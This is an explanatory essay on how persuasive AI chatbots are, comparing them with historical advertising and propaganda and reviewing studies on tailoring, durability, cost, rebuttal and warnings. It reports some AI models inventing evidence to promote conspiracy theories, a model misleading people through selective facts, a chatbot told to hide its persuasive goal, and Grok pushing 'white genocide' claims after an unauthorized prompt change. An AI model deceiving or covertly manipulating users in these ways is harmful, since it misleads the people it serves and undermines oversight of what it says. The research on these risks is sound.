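Companies kept spending on advertising partly because they could not tell whether it worked. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 field experiments with large American retailers and brokerages, covering $2.8 million of online advertising. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. Even advertisers who ran large randomized experiments often couldn't tell a good investment from a bad one, though the returns weren't necessarily small.

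People's purchases vary so much that even a large experiment can miss a profitable campaign. In the 2013 draft, a typical campaign cost 14 cents per person and had to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. Average sales were $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75. An experiment on 200,000 people would fail to detect a campaign that earned this return about three times in four.

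Without an experiment, a company can easily make its advertising look far more effective than it is. Suppose an advertisement costs half a cent to show and each extra sale earns $30. The advertisement breaks even if it wins one additional buyer for every 6,000 times it is shown. If the company shows it to people who were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy, simply comparing them with everyone else will produce an apparent effect 600 times as large as the one needed to break even.

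Shapiro and colleagues add that managers may fear for their jobs if their advertising turns out to be unprofitable. Managers may also have trusted earlier published studies, which on average found effects more than six times as large. Bernays, like managers who fear for their jobs, had a reason not to test his campaigns, because bad results could have hurt him. Companies that now sell persuasive chatbots have much the same reason.

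### What a profile adds

Tailoring might overcome saturation, since an argument that bores one voter may be new to another. The idea is older than chatbots. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* cites laboratory studies in which appeals worked better when they matched people's psychological characteristics.

Tappin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, found one of the more favourable results for personalization in politics. They tested a set of policy advertisements in advance, then used machine learning to choose which one to show each person. On average, this was at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives, including showing everyone the single best advertisement. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies, and they found no further gain from targeting on more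 than one characteristic.

A language model can write a new message for each person instead of choosing from a set of prewritten messages. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested this with 8,587 people in *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*. GPT-4's messages moved opinion by 4.8 points when tailored to people's demographic and political details and by 6.2 points when untailored. The difference could easily be due to chance.

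Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, had GPT-4 imitate the language and beliefs of the reader's own party. On average, these messages were no more persuasive than ones that imitated the other party or neither. Poor imitation may explain this, since readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time. On two issues, though, messages in the voice of the reader's party were more persuasive than messages in the other party's voice, by 4.3 points when arguing that American elections are rigged and by 3.7 points when arguing against vaccine mandates.

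*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) seems to contradict this. In short online debates, GPT-4 given details such as its opponent's age, education and party had 81% higher odds than a human debater of increasing the opponent's agreement. Without those details, its lead over humans was smaller and not statistically significant. But the human debaters in the 81% comparison didn't have those details either, so the figure combines the effect of personalization with any advantage GPT-4 had without it.

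In the largest test of personalization, the December 2025 *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. They put information about the participant in the model's instructions, trained models on personalized conversations, or used the information to help choose the most persuasive reply. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point.

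These studies disagree partly because they compare tailoring with different things. The natural way to find out what a profile adds is to compare the same model with and without it, and the two largest studies that did this found little or no benefit. The choice of traits also matters, since age and education are probably weak guides to which argument will convince someone. Choosing among ready-made advertisements, as Tappin and colleagues did, can help only if different people respond best to different ones.

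### Answering a person's own objections

In the *Science* study, even the chatbot without personal information held a conversation with participants. One personalization method gave the model the participant's initial rating of the policy and their written reasons for it, but an ordinary chatbot could learn much the same by asking. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a model gains from having this information in advance, not what it gains from being able to respond to what someone says.

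The gap between conversations and written messages is a rough measure of the second gain. In the same study, it was about 3 to 3.6 points, roughly seven to eight times the average gain from personalization. Some of this must come from the extra text and time, since the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A cleaner test would hold the length constant and vary only whether the model's replies depended on what people wrote.

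Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) relied heavily on this kind of response in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 argued against that evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average. A demographic profile would have contained very little information about which evidence to rebut.

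### How long does the effect last?

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their comparison of AI with expert persuaders. Of the 4,055 people in the three experiments on policy opinions, 2,782 answered, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect when people received another £1 about four and a half months later.

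After ten months, the AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans had (14% against 5%). The researchers had some reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster, because its long, rapid messages gave people less chance to think critically, and opinions formed without much thought tend not to last. However, the AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points, so by then it mattered much less who had persuaded people.

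More of the effect remained in studies with shorter follow-ups. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment on college tuition for illegal immigrants, the chatbot's effect on support was about 13 points at first and about 5 points five weeks later. On an index of three related questions, a little over half of the effect remained, and the effect of a three-minute video of a teacher faded at almost the same rate.

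People don't seem to forget at a constant rate. If 40% of an effect survived each month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months (0.4¹⁰), rather than 14%. Most of the loss probably comes in the first few weeks, and a small remainder lasts much longer. This comparison combines different models and issues, so it is weak evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

The conspiracy study is an exception, because the reduction in belief had not shrunk two months later. This may be because people who learn that a piece of evidence is false have little reason to believe it again, whereas news about a policy keeps giving them reasons to change their minds back. But even the 1.9-point effect that remained after ten months lasted longer than the effect of Rick Perry's television advertisements in Texas, which vanished within a week.

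### What does it cost to persuade one person?

Chen and colleagues' cost estimate combines persuasion, forgetting and the price of attention:

$$\text{cost per person persuaded} = \frac{\text{cost of finding a listener} + \text{cost of the message}}{\text{lasting effect}}$$

The researchers used the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks, which means that 20 conversations produce one additional supporter. They then tried three ways of finding people to talk to. An advertisement on Meta's platforms cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. A second advertisement, which offered people $1 for a conversation, produced 102 conversations for about $264, including those payments. The third method was recruiting through Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

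The comparison with ordinary advertising depends heavily on how much of an effect measured in a survey would carry over to real life. Chen and colleagues assumed that 1% of the effect would carry over for YouTube advertisements, the lowest guess in their survey of experts, and that all of it would for the chatbot. The table adds two calculations to theirs, one for a chatbot that already has listeners and one that uses the experts' median guess of 14% for the advertisements.

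| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Lasting effect (points) | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement and $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Chatbot, listeners already there | $0.05 | 5 | $1 |
| YouTube advertisement, 1% of effect survives | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| YouTube advertisement, 14% of effect survives | $0.05 | 0.7 | $7 |

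The chatbot is cheaper than the advertisement at 1%, but at 14% the advertisement costs about a seventh as much as the cheapest chatbot that has to recruit its listeners. The $100 figure is therefore poor evidence that AI has made persuasion cheaper. All of these figures also count anyone who changed their opinion on a tuition policy as a persuaded voter, although that person may not vote differently.

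AI has already cut the message to only 1% to 2% of the cost of each recruited conversation, so it can now lower the total mainly by increasing the effect. Chen and colleagues later measured a 20-point effect on the tuition policy with newer models. If that effect faded at the same rate, the Prolific figure would fall from $48 to about $31. But a better model doesn't make listeners cheaper to find, and there is little sign that it makes people remember for longer. If only the 1.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found after ten months counted, the Prolific figure would be about $126.

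Finding enough listeners may be harder than paying for them. Of the roughly 8,250 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. About the same share of Wisconsin voters replied to a chatbot's texts in 2026. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the offer to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 people, and they think this estimate may be too high because a university ran the advertisement. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers have focused too much on how persuasive messages are and too little on how many people see them.

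A company with a popular chatbot has already paid to attract its users, so its costs could be much closer to $1 per person. But to get costs that low, it would have to turn ordinary use into open conversations about a policy. The covert remarks in the eight-week basic-income experiment had only about a tenth of the effect of one such conversation.

### Could repetition make up for forgetting?

If people forget most of a conversation, a campaign could simply talk to them again. Suppose each monthly conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of the accumulated effect survives to the next month. If every conversation works as well as the first, the effect just after each one climbs towards

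$$\frac{10}{1 - 0.4} \approx 17 \text{ points}$$

Suppose instead that each conversation adds half as much as the one before. The effect just after each conversation would then be 10 points, 9, 6, 4, 2 and, in the sixth month, about 1. This version assumes a lot of saturation, whereas the first assumed none. Each conversation could also simply remind people of what they have forgotten, which would keep bringing the effect back to 10.

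There isn't yet good evidence to choose between these. A television advertisement repeats the same argument, while a chatbot could make a new one each month, but it would presumably use its best arguments first. The people whom a campaign most needs to persuade may also tire of it soonest. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. Those biased against scientific authority found the messages increasingly exhausting and became less likely to support action, while those biased in its favour became more likely to support it. A chatbot might avoid some of this fatigue by detecting when someone is bored, but the person could also end the conversation.

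Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations sustain or build on the effect of the first. The basic-income experiment lasted eight weeks, but its repeated messages were a sentence or two within conversations about something else. A useful test would randomly assign some people to a single open conversation and others to one every month, then survey both groups long after the last conversation.

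Repetition would also cost more than one might expect. At Prolific's prices, a conversation every month for a year would cost about $29 per person, of which computing would be 60 cents. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect most people to go on consuming little political news even when AI is everywhere, and expect lasting changes in public opinion to remain difficult to achieve. They are probably right about campaigns that have to recruit their listeners every month. It is less clear that they are right about a chatbot people already open every day, because its operator could repeat the conversation for five cents if users were willing to have it.

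## Would opposing messages cancel AI persuasion?

Opposing messages can cancel much of a campaign's effect when they reach the same people at about the same time. In the late 1960s, American television carried anti-smoking messages alongside cigarette commercials, and smoking fell. In recent experiments, a second chatbot has undone the first one's persuasion. But in each case somebody arranged for people to hear both sides. Nobody does that for private conversations with chatbots, and the companies that supply the models can decide which arguments the models make.

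### Free replies to cigarette commercials

In the 1960s John Banzhaf, a lawyer, asked the New York station WCBS-TV for free time to answer its cigarette commercials. He argued that commercials showing smokers as virile or sophisticated took one side of a controversial public issue. The Fairness Doctrine, a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rule, required stations to give time to contrasting views on such issues. The FCC agreed with Banzhaf in a letter of 2 June 1967, which the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy quotes. It refused him equal time but told the station to provide "a significant amount of time for the other viewpoint" every week. Broadcasters asked for a stay, but the FCC's *Applicability of the Fairness Doctrine to Cigarette Advertising* (1967) upheld the requirement that September.

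The June letter set no ratio of anti-smoking messages to cigarette commercials. Lewit, Coate and Grossman (1981), in *The Effects of Government Regulation on Teenage Smoking*, report that the three networks aired 1,300 anti-smoking messages in 1968 and 1,560 in 1970. The 1970 messages were worth $75 million, about a third of the value of the cigarette commercials. EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban* gives the requirement as one message for every three commercials, which matches the ratio of airtime value.

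Cigarette consumption per adult fell every year that the messages ran, according to the Surgeon General's 1989 review, *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*. EBSCO says the companies' sales had dropped nearly 7% by 1970 and attributes the whole drop to the messages. That is too confident, because the real price of cigarettes also rose every year from 1964 to 1972, and smokers were still reacting to the Surgeon General's 1964 report.

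Economists have tried to separate these causes. James Hamilton estimated in 1972 that cigarette advertising raised consumption by 95 cigarettes per person a year and that the anti-smoking messages lowered it by 531. By his estimates, the messages had more than five times the effect of the commercials, although they had a third of the airtime. Kenneth Warner also found a large effect, and the highest estimates in the 1989 review reach 14% of consumption. Others found much smaller effects, and R. A. Ippolito and two colleagues found no separate effect, attributing the decline to a delayed response to the 1964 report.

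The dispute is hard to settle because most of these studies recorded only whether the messages were present in a given year, so anything else that changed in the same years could look like an effect of the messages. Lewit and colleagues had better data on teenagers, from a health survey of 5,308 people aged 12 to 17, a third of whom answered before the messages began. After adjusting for price and family background, they found that the smoking rate was 3 percentage points lower during the messages than before. It was 5.2 points lower in the first year and 2 to 3 points lower in each of the next two, so the messages may have lost some of their effect as they became familiar.

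The survey also covered television viewing. Each additional hour of viewing went with a 1.1-point higher chance of smoking before the messages and a 0.3-point higher chance during them. Teenagers who watch a lot of television may differ in other ways, but it's not obvious why those differences would have shrunk in July 1967. This is therefore fairly good evidence that the messages offset much of whatever influence the commercials had on teenagers.

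### What happened when both left the air

Congress banned cigarette commercials on radio and television starting in January 1971. Stations then no longer had to balance the commercials with anti-smoking messages, and the number of those messages fell by almost 80% from its 1969 level. Lewit and colleagues add that many of the remaining messages ran when few young people were watching.

According to EBSCO, the tobacco companies were prepared by 1970 to give up broadcast advertising voluntarily if the anti-smoking messages stopped too. The political scientist Gideon Doron called the ban on broadcast cigarette advertising a neat example of an industry using regulation for its own purposes, and pointed out that consumption had been falling before 1971 and then began to rise. Congress had viewed the ban differently, and in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971) the court cited evidence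 that the most persuasive cigarette advertising was on radio and television.

By Hamilton's figures, the ban was a mistake. If the effect of the anti-smoking messages was proportional to their number, losing four-fifths of them would have added about 425 cigarettes per person a year, while losing the commercials would have removed only 95. But several later studies found that the ban reduced smoking slightly. Another theory was that the ban raised consumption by saving the companies money, which let them cut prices. The 1989 review rejects the premise about savings, because advertising spending recovered and by the mid-1970s exceeded its old level in real terms. Teenage smoking rose by 0.4 points between 1970 and 1974, but Lewit and colleagues think cheaper cigarettes can explain that. The best argument for the ban was probably its effect on a generation that grew up without cigarette commercials,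 which none of these studies could measure.

The effect of the ban is therefore uncertain, but the health messages probably reduced smoking. *Studying the Effects of Alcohol Advertising on Consumption*, a later review, cites several studies that reached this conclusion. The tobacco companies were largely using commercials to compete for one another's customers, most of whom already knew the brands, whereas the health messages gave people a reason to stop smoking or never start. A smaller campaign can more than cancel a larger one if its message is more useful to the audience.

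### When do opposing campaigns cancel?

Two opposing campaigns cancel only if they have similar effects on the same audience at similar times. Similar resources help, mainly by letting the campaigns reach similar numbers of people. Suppose both campaigns move their listeners by 10 points in opposite directions, but one reaches 40% of the public and the other 10%. The first moves average opinion by 4 points and the second by 1, for a net shift of 3 points toward the larger campaign's position.

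Timing matters because persuasion fades. In the *Science* study of 19 models, about 40% of the effect of a conversation remained after a month. Suppose two opposing campaigns each move voters by 10 points, one a month before an election and the other the day before. At that rate, the first campaign would have about 4 points left on election day and the second about 10, a net gain of about 6 points for the later campaign.

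Opposing messages may not cancel if they reach different people. If each campaign reaches only its own half of the public and moves that half 10 points toward its side, average opinion stays the same but the two halves end up 20 points further apart. Political advertising on Facebook in 2020 worked somewhat like this, since most users saw their own party's advertisements. The anti-smoking messages avoided the problem by running on the same stations as the cigarette commercials. They also reached people whom earlier health news had missed. *Fighting Tobacco Smoking* reports that poorer Americans responded much more to these broadcasts than to the health scares of the 1950s, which had mostly appeared in print.

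Chatbots have so far persuaded people in both directions. In the 2024 election experiment, chatbots for Trump and for Harris each moved the other candidate's voters by a few points, though news accounts disagree about which had the larger effect. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that chatbots supporting a voter's own candidate had little effect. If both campaigns had used such chatbots on equal numbers of opposing voters, their effects on the overall result would have mostly cancelled, even though many individual voters had shifted.

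Unequal access to AI could keep opposing messages from cancelling out. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests of persuasion could come to depend on who has the most capable systems rather than who has the stronger case. In their experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people initially fairly opposed to the policy and 3.7 points among those initially fairly favourable. A campaign that used human persuaders against an opponent with AI might therefore lose the most ground among its own supporters, since they would tend to start out opposed to the other side's position.

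Opinion might still shift when rivals are evenly matched. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models political elites who can buy persuasion more cheaply as AI improves. A single elite prefers a society that is almost evenly divided, because a small push can then change the majority. When there are two rivals, each also has a reason to move opinion further from an even split, so that reversing the shift is expensive for the other. Competition could therefore reduce polarization or increase it, depending on which motive is stronger. This is a theoretical result, and real campaigns may not plan that far ahead.

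### Two AIs and one listener

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had AIs argue both sides of a question to the same person. They asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the participant could question either. In others, a single GPT-4o argued for one side, which was the wrong side half the time.

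Participants' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with two AIs, but slipped from 61% to 60% with one. Participants who had started with the right answer kept it in only 49% of the sessions in which a single AI argued against them.

Participants changed their answers in 24% to 28% of debates between two AIs, compared with 35% to 38% of sessions with one AI, so the second AI didn't simply cancel the first. A larger share of the changes in debates were toward the right answer. Participants with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of sessions with one AI. The benefit for sceptics was smaller and could have been due to chance.

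Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found something similar with newer models and less political subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote three short arguments each. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read these arguments, but did not improve with a single AI advocate (51% before, 49% after). The size of the advantage is uncertain because the groups started at different levels and were small, with about 90 people in the first and 80 in the second, judging by the percentages.

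Both experiments used questions with factual answers. People who hear accurate arguments from both sides about, for example, how high the minimum wage should be might still disagree about what matters, so their opinions could move in either direction or not at all. The participants also had to read both sides, but someone who chats with a persuasive AI at home can stop without hearing the other side.

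### Conspiracy theories and corrections

The opposing side often speaks later, after people have already changed their minds. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then talked to a chatbot that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The results were similar with the safeguards in place.

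The misled participants then learned that the chatbot had made false claims, and a second chatbot rebutted those claims. In the first experiment, the correction more than cancelled the original persuasion. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below its level before the first chatbot persuaded them.

Telling the chatbot to use only accurate arguments also helped a great deal. It cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points, while arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11 points. The share of false claims in the arguments for the theories fell from 23% to 6%. In about 15% of these conversations, the chatbot didn't promote the theory, and often argued against it as it laid out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of its usual effect. It achieved this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which a fact-checker rating each sentence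 separately would largely miss.

Costello and colleagues found that the truth had one clear advantage, which was in what people were willing to share. After conversations that argued against a theory, the share of people who said they would share a post supporting it fell by 24 points, and the share who would share a post opposing it rose by 22. Conversations that promoted a theory had much less effect. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. Costello and colleagues suggest that this could give debunking chatbots an advantage over chatbots that promote theories if both were operating at once. However, participants were only asked about hypothetical posts.

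### Answering an argument nobody else has seen

The researchers in these experiments knew what the first chatbot had said, so the second could rebut each false claim. It also reached every participant straight away. A real opponent could rarely do either.

Banzhaf could watch the commercials he objected to, and in 1914 the Colorado miners' union could read Ivy Lee's leaflets before it imitated them. Opponents can't see a chatbot conversation unless the user shares it, and each conversation can be different. In the conspiracy experiments, the chatbot made about a dozen checkable claims per conversation that bore directly on the theory. An opponent would have to guess which claims a person had heard, or answer all the common ones and hope to reach the people who had heard them.

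On familiar subjects, opponents may be able to guess well enough what a chatbot is telling people. Democrats know roughly what a Republican chatbot will say about taxes, and can prepare a reply without seeing a transcript. Opponents can also pose as ordinary users and record what the chatbot tells them, although it might give other people different arguments. Or they could attack the chatbot's neutrality. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe, 2026) found that such attacks made a chatbot less persuasive. Opponents will have the most trouble with false claims about obscure subjects, which few people would think to rebut in advance.

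Secrecy also limits persuasion. Covert remarks did so little in the basic-income experiment that Velez and colleagues concluded an AI company would need to argue openly to have a meaningful effect, which would make it easier to regulate and more likely to anger customers. If millions of people had openly persuasive conversations, some would post them online and opponents would learn the main arguments. But opponents would mostly rebut them in articles or speeches, and in the *Science* study a written message changed people's views about two-thirds as much as a conversation did.

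AI could also help the side that has to reply. A chatbot can now check a claim while someone waits, which used to take a person hours. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) examines this use on theories that were still developing, when corrections are probably most valuable. Small groups can also use a model to draft and translate their arguments and answer questions from the public, work that only well-funded campaigns could once afford.

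But groups with little money usually have small audiences too. At the prices Chen and colleagues paid to recruit people, $100,000 would buy only about 27,000 to 42,000 conversations. An opponent with thirty times the budget could still talk to about thirty times as many people. Cheap AI gives both sides good arguments but does much less to equalize their audiences. The Fairness Doctrine did more for anti-smoking groups because it gave them airtime on stations smokers already watched.

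### Who decides what a chatbot will argue?

The companies that build language models can decide which arguments the models will make. In the last of the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues told four leading models to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually did so, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 complied in only 21% of conversations and more often argued against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was assigned to persuade.

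So a company can build a model that mostly refuses to spread conspiracy theories, but a campaign that wanted to spread them could have used one of the other three. A refusal that applied to only one side of an ordinary political dispute would be more worrying. If the leading models argued for a tax cut but not against it, opponents would have to use human writers or downloadable models. They might not be far behind, since a small downloadable model trained in the *Science* study persuaded about as well as the older GPT-4o.

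A company can also change what its chatbot tells people who haven't asked for an argument. The best-documented case is Grok, a chatbot run by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions in public posts on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, it kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok answered and then went on about attacks on white farmers.

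xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had got around the company's review process for such changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised additional checks and began publishing Grok's prompts so that the public could review them, IT-Online reports. It had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident that February, as The Decoder (2025) points out. Novak (2026), in *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, attributes other episodes, including one in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler", to Musk's own tinkering.

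No one has measured whether the South Africa posts changed anyone's mind. They may well have backfired, since people who asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball got replies about farm attacks. But the episode shows how little effort it takes to put one message into a chatbot's answers to unrelated questions. A television advertiser had to buy time from each network, and the networks' other customers could buy time too. A company that runs a chatbot can change the chatbot's answers without anyone's permission, and opponents have no right to add a reply.

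People noticed the change to Grok quickly because the answers were public and mostly irrelevant to the questions. A company that slanted only its answers to political questions, in private conversations, would be much harder to catch. Publishing the prompt would help if the slant came from an instruction like the one xAI described, but it would not reveal a slant trained into the model.

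## Does distrust protect people from AI persuasion?

Distrust partly protects people, depending on what they distrust. In experiments, telling people just before a conversation that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them has reduced how much it persuades them by up to about half. Telling them only that it is an AI makes almost no difference. American experience after the First World War suggests two problems with relying on suspicion. Once Americans became suspicious of propaganda, persuaders learned to hide their involvement, and people dismissed some true reports along with the false ones.

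### The backlash against wartime propaganda

In the decade after the First World War, many people in Britain and America concluded that their governments had tricked them. In 1917 British newspapers had reported that Germany was boiling down its dead soldiers for fat. The British foreign secretary accepted in 1925 that the story was false, and the Labour politician Arthur Ponsonby collected it with many other false stories in *Falsehood in War-Time* (1928). By 1937 roughly two-thirds of Americans polled by Gallup said that entering the war had been a mistake. The disappointing peace must explain part of that, but by then even Bernays avoided the word "propaganda" when describing his business.

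Some of this doubt went too far. German troops did kill about 6,500 Belgian and French civilians in 1914, but many people later dismissed those killings as invented too.

Distrust did more harm in the next war. In August 1943 Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, doubted reports that Germany was killing people in gas chambers. They reminded him of the story about soldiers' bodies. He complained that this story had led people to brush aside true accounts of German crimes, yet he was now doing the same. In a Gallup poll that January, only 47% of Americans believed reports that Germans had killed two million Jews in Europe, while 29% thought they were a rumour. Antisemitism and the scale of the killing also made the reports hard to accept, so we can't tell how much of the disbelief came from the earlier propaganda.

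### The electric companies' campaign

People who distrust propaganda can still read it without knowing it. In the 1920s the National Electric Light Association, a trade group for private power companies, campaigned against public ownership of electricity. Nye's *Public Relations as Covert Political Communication* describes a news agency that the association secretly supported and the articles and editorials that its publicity staff sent to newspapers. Missouri papers printed the equivalent of 334 pages of material without acknowledging its source. More than a tenth of it consisted of editorials and letters from prominent citizens, and the association's publicity staff had written many of the letters.

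The association also paid for a 1926 pamphlet by E. A. Stewart, an engineering professor at the University of Minnesota, and sent it to every member of Congress without mentioning its own role. Stewart reported that he had found no "miracle of cheap electricity" on farms in Ontario, which had a large public power system. According to Nye, though, Ontario farmers paid on average only 40% of what American farmers paid. Nye thinks such material was effective because it was disguised, since few people would have bothered to read it if it had been presented as a political advertisement.

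In 1928 the Senate ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, to investigate the utilities. The Harvard Crimson reported that the inquiry uncovered what critics called a "propaganda machine" working through the press, schools and colleges. Time's *Indoctrination of Youth* describes how the National Education Association, alarmed by the utilities' influence in schools, appointed ten teachers, headmasters and deans to look into it. The FTC's own history records 96 volumes of reports by 1935 and five front-page headlines in the *New York Times* in May 1931 about ties between utilities and newspapers.

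The exposure led the trade group to dissolve in 1933, although the industry immediately set up another. The FTC says its inquiry helped bring about four laws, including the Securities Act of 1933, but it attributes them to its findings on financial abuses rather than on propaganda. Private ownership survived, and in 1978 private companies still had more than five times the generating capacity of public ones. They had built most of the system before the hearings, so the public became angry rather late to change who owned it. The tobacco companies' documents also came out after the companies had gained decades of delay.

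### Teaching people to recognize propaganda

The Institute for Propaganda Analysis tried to prepare people for propaganda before they encountered it. Clyde Miller, a former newspaper reporter, founded it in 1937 with a staff of seven and $10,000 from the department-store owner Edward Filene, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The institute published a monthly bulletin until 1941 and promoted study groups in public schools, according to the New York Public Library, which holds its papers. Schiffrin adds that it produced an anti-racism curriculum.

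The institute is best known for a list of seven propaganda devices, including name-calling, testimonials and "card stacking", which means choosing the facts that favour one side. Sproule traces the list to *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937), an unsigned article in the second issue of the institute's bulletin. The article argued that propaganda fools people "chiefly because we don't recognize it", and that the devices work on emotions rather than reason.

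Most of the list would help little against the chatbots in recent experiments, which persuade mainly with facts and evidence. Card stacking is the exception, but it is also the hardest device to spot because readers have to know which facts are missing.

As the country mobilized for war, critics attacked the institute as un-American. It was also short of money and stopped work in early 1942. It's unclear whether its lessons made anyone harder to persuade. But after two decades of public argument about propaganda, the AMA's 1949 campaign still sold a great deal of private insurance and probably turned some people against Truman's plan. Knowing that propaganda exists evidently wasn't enough to protect them.

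### Why knowing about a motive makes people resist

In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed a theory of how people use "persuasion knowledge" to cope with attempts to persuade them. Persuasion knowledge is a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them, and what they know about the persuader's goals and methods. People build it up over years of dealing with salespeople and advertisements.

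People interpret the same words differently once they notice a motive behind them. A compliment on a coat is pleasant from a friend but sounds like part of the sale from a shop assistant. The customer may then discount it or start thinking of reasons not to buy the coat. People also dislike feeling pushed, and may resist simply to stay free to choose.

On this theory, a warning should help only if it reveals a motive people hadn't already noticed. Readers of the bacon stories in the 1920s would have learned a lot from the words "Beech-Nut paid for this survey", but nothing new from the label "advertisement" on an obvious bacon advertisement.

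### Testing warnings on chatbot users

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans. The warning was that language models can be wrong, can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", and may present one side of an issue because of their instructions. People then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first of two experiments, and one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5 in the second. The chatbot argued against each person's starting view unless that view was near the middle of the scale.

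The warning reduced attitude change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). General trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. Also telling some people in the second experiment which side the chatbot would argue had no detectable extra benefit.

The 48% figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The warning reduced persuasion by an average of 2.1 points, while people without a warning moved by an average of 8.4, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. The two averages weight the experiments differently, so a quarter isn't a better estimate than a half. The warning may also have prevented a larger share of the persuasion than either figure implies, because not all of the 8.4 points was persuasion. People with strong views often give milder answers the second time they are asked, even if nothing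 has persuaded them.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, by Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr, compared a warning about motive with a plain AI label. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked to the same persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies. Their views moved by 12.6 points when they saw no label and by 13.1 points when they saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. A third group, which saw the label along with the position the chatbot would argue and its actual instructions, including one to conceal its goal, moved by 6.3 points.

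Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who had seen the instructions argued back more and were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, as Friestad and Wright's theory predicts. They didn't become noticeably angrier. The instructions revealed both the chatbot's goal and that it was supposed to hide that goal, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Learning that the chatbot was supposed to hide its goal would make most people suspicious.

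DiGiuseppe and Robison tested a political cue instead. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before ChatGPT tried to correct the belief, some participants read that its training data leaned towards the other party. The strongest version added facts about the political ties of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was likely to dislike. This reduced the chatbot's effect by 28%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%.

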